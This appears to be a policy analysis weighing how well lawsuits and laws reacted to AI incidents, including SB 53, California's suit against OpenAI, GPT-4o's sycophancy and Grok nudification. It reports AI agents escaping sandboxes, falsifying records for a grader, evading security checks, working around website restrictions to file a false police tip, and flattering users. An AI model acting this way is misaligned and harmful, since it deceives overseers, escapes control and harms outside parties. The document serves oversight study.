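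KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to the law's exclusion of the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception itself. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and the agents falsified records and evaded automated security checks. However, the falsifications were small and mostly meant for a grader, and the law also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow's reading is defensible, but a court might not share it.

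Even a clear duty to report the attack would have made little difference. Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, counting from 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. Counting from the June alert, it would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. Only a report on the May sighting, due by 10 June, would have reached officials in time, and nothing that had happened by then came close to the legal threshold. A 24-hour deadline like the one in AB 1 would have moved the June report up to 28 June, if the law counted such an alert as an incident.

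Officials would also have needed more information than the law requires in an incident report. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Someone at the agency would have had to ask follow-up questions within days.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An annual audit could easily have missed a weakness that agents started exploiting in May, though a good auditor might have asked beforehand who had the authority to stop a test.

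### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under much older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it ran its tests. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

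The accusation of deception depends on what OpenAI had promised. The state could compare the company's conduct with its public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. Voluntary safety documents can therefore matter in court even if nobody enforced them at the time, which also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

The state's investigation uncovered facts that OpenAI had not volunteered. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta says the company still refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

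The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how the company runs its tests would probably matter more. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

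### Anthropic's false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

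In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both 2026) covered the reaction. The tip ended up as spam and apparently did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The public learned of the tip 10 to 14 weeks after it was submitted, depending on the exact date in July. As far as the public record shows, no AI regulator has acted on it.

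Haiku 4.5 was a small model that had been on sale since October 2025. Any checks tied to its release were about nine months old, and a law limited to the most capable models might not have covered it. The problem came from giving an ordinary model access to live websites without monitoring its submissions closely enough. A more convincing tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

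SB 53 would not have required a report on this either. KQED points out that companies have no duty to disclose AI incidents publicly, although California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches. A similar duty to tell anyone whose systems an agent has misused would impose little burden, and it would have helped the Philadelphia police more than a confidential report to an emergency agency.

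### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, including plans to stop taking medication. Sam Altman acknowledged the problem on 27 April, and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well on its standard tests before release and that the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the other results over the testers' impressions.

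This was a limited trial of the sort that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend in their economic model, and a regulator that relied on it would have wrongly approved the product. The trial measured whether people liked the AI model's replies, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, so similar preferences helped both to cause the problem and to hide it.

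A better test was possible, because *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had documented the tendency to flatter users in several assistants. But a legal duty to test for catastrophic risks, like California's, would not have led anyone to test for flattery.

Reaction worked well here, and no regulator had to act, because millions of people could see the change and OpenAI still controlled the model. A milder or more gradual version of the same fault would be harder to spot, since users would have no sudden change to complain about. In December 2025, more than seven months after the update, a large group of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. Boone notes that at least eight states are now suing OpenAI over chatbots that allegedly seem agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Those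 lawsuits cover far more than one update, which suggests that withdrawing it solved only part of the problem.

### Nudification tools

Around the end of 2025, many users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the clothes from photographs of real people. In a statement on its investigation, the California Attorney General's office cited an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok generated between Christmas and New Year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children.

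California opened its investigation in mid-January 2026, about three weeks after the outcry began. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that xAI says it blocks such images in places where they are illegal. Under that policy, people's protection depends on their local law.

The EU amended its AI Act to ban AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The law therefore came about 7 months after the outcry, and the ban applied after about 11 months.

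That is fast compared with the 64 months the EU spent on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers could react quickly because the Act, an earlier and partly anticipatory law, already had a list of banned practices they could add to, and they were already amending it for other reasons.

The response looks much slower if the count starts with an earlier outcry. In September 2023, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of local schoolgirls. The ban began to apply more than 38 months later. Negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act three months after the Spanish case, and they required labels on deepfakes instead of banning the tools. They already knew about the harm, so the delay here had more to do with political priorities than with missing evidence.

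A ban on suppliers also doesn't address all of the harm. Victims can't take back pictures that strangers have already copied, and people can still run freely available image models on their own computers.

### Whether reaction came too late

The table measures each delay from the start of the harmful event.

| Case | Developer knew | Public knew | An early official step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
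| Hugging Face | 9 days | 5 days (break-in), 10 days (cause) | 24 days: letter from states | Lawsuit after 128 days |
| False police tip | Up to about 2 months | 10 to 14 weeks | None known | Anthropic suspended internet access |
| GPT-4o update | 2 days | Within days | 7 months: letter from states | OpenAI began withdrawal after 3 days |
| Nudification with Grok | Within days | Within days | 3 weeks: California's investigation | EU ban after 11 months |

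Whenever officials acted, they did so after the damage, but acting faster would not always have helped. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so even an extremely fast prosecutor could not have prevented it. Stopping it required action between late May and early July, when only OpenAI had the information. Faster action could have helped with nudification, because the harm continued and every month without a ban could bring new victims.

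The incidents gave lawmakers evidence they had lacked. Eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 in 2024, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Within two months of OpenAI's announcement in July 2026, Governor Newsom had ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and legislators introduced AB 1 in December. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders, who had also opposed SB 1047, now want a stronger SB 53. But Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

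OpenAI also reacted to the incident by adopting anticipatory measures of its own. It paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security, Fortune (2026) reported. According to CyberScoop, the company promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, to pause work automatically if the problem is not resolved, and to run its safety tests on models it does not release.

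But some of the evidence existed before anyone was attacked. KQED reports that in April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. That result did not prompt an executive order or a lawsuit. Lawmakers seem to respond more strongly to harm to an outsider than to a worrying test result, even when the test shows much the same ability. If so, requiring companies to publish more test results may not lead to earlier action unless the law states in advance what officials must do about a bad result.

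The Hugging Face attack also gave lawmakers evidence while doing fairly little damage. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, and the company reported no effect on other customer-facing models or data. They acted conspicuously, knocking out one of OpenAI's own services a week before the attack, and they targeted a company capable of detecting them. If the agents had been more careful, or the victim less capable, lawmakers might have had far less evidence.

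### What four cases cannot show

These four cases are included because someone noticed them and they became public. Hugging Face detected an intruder, ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery, and people saw the fake images online. The police tip became public only because Anthropic found and reported it. KQED warned in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no incidents, and Meta later disclosed some of its own. The four cases are therefore weak evidence of how often models cause harm, and they probably overrepresent harm that is easy to see.

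Successful prevention is even harder to see. Suppose early checks stop nine out of ten dangerous models. The news would cover only the tenth, and someone who judged the checks by the news would conclude that they always fail. The same bias hides some successes of reactive oversight, because a company that drops a risky product for fear of being sued rarely announces it.

Reports of near misses can fill part of this gap. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Aviation authorities have collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots for decades, and an AI regulator could do the same with developers. The regulator would also need to know how many tests each company runs, because more than 80 losses of control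 would be alarming in 1,000 tests but much less so in 10 million. OpenAI has not published its total number of tests.
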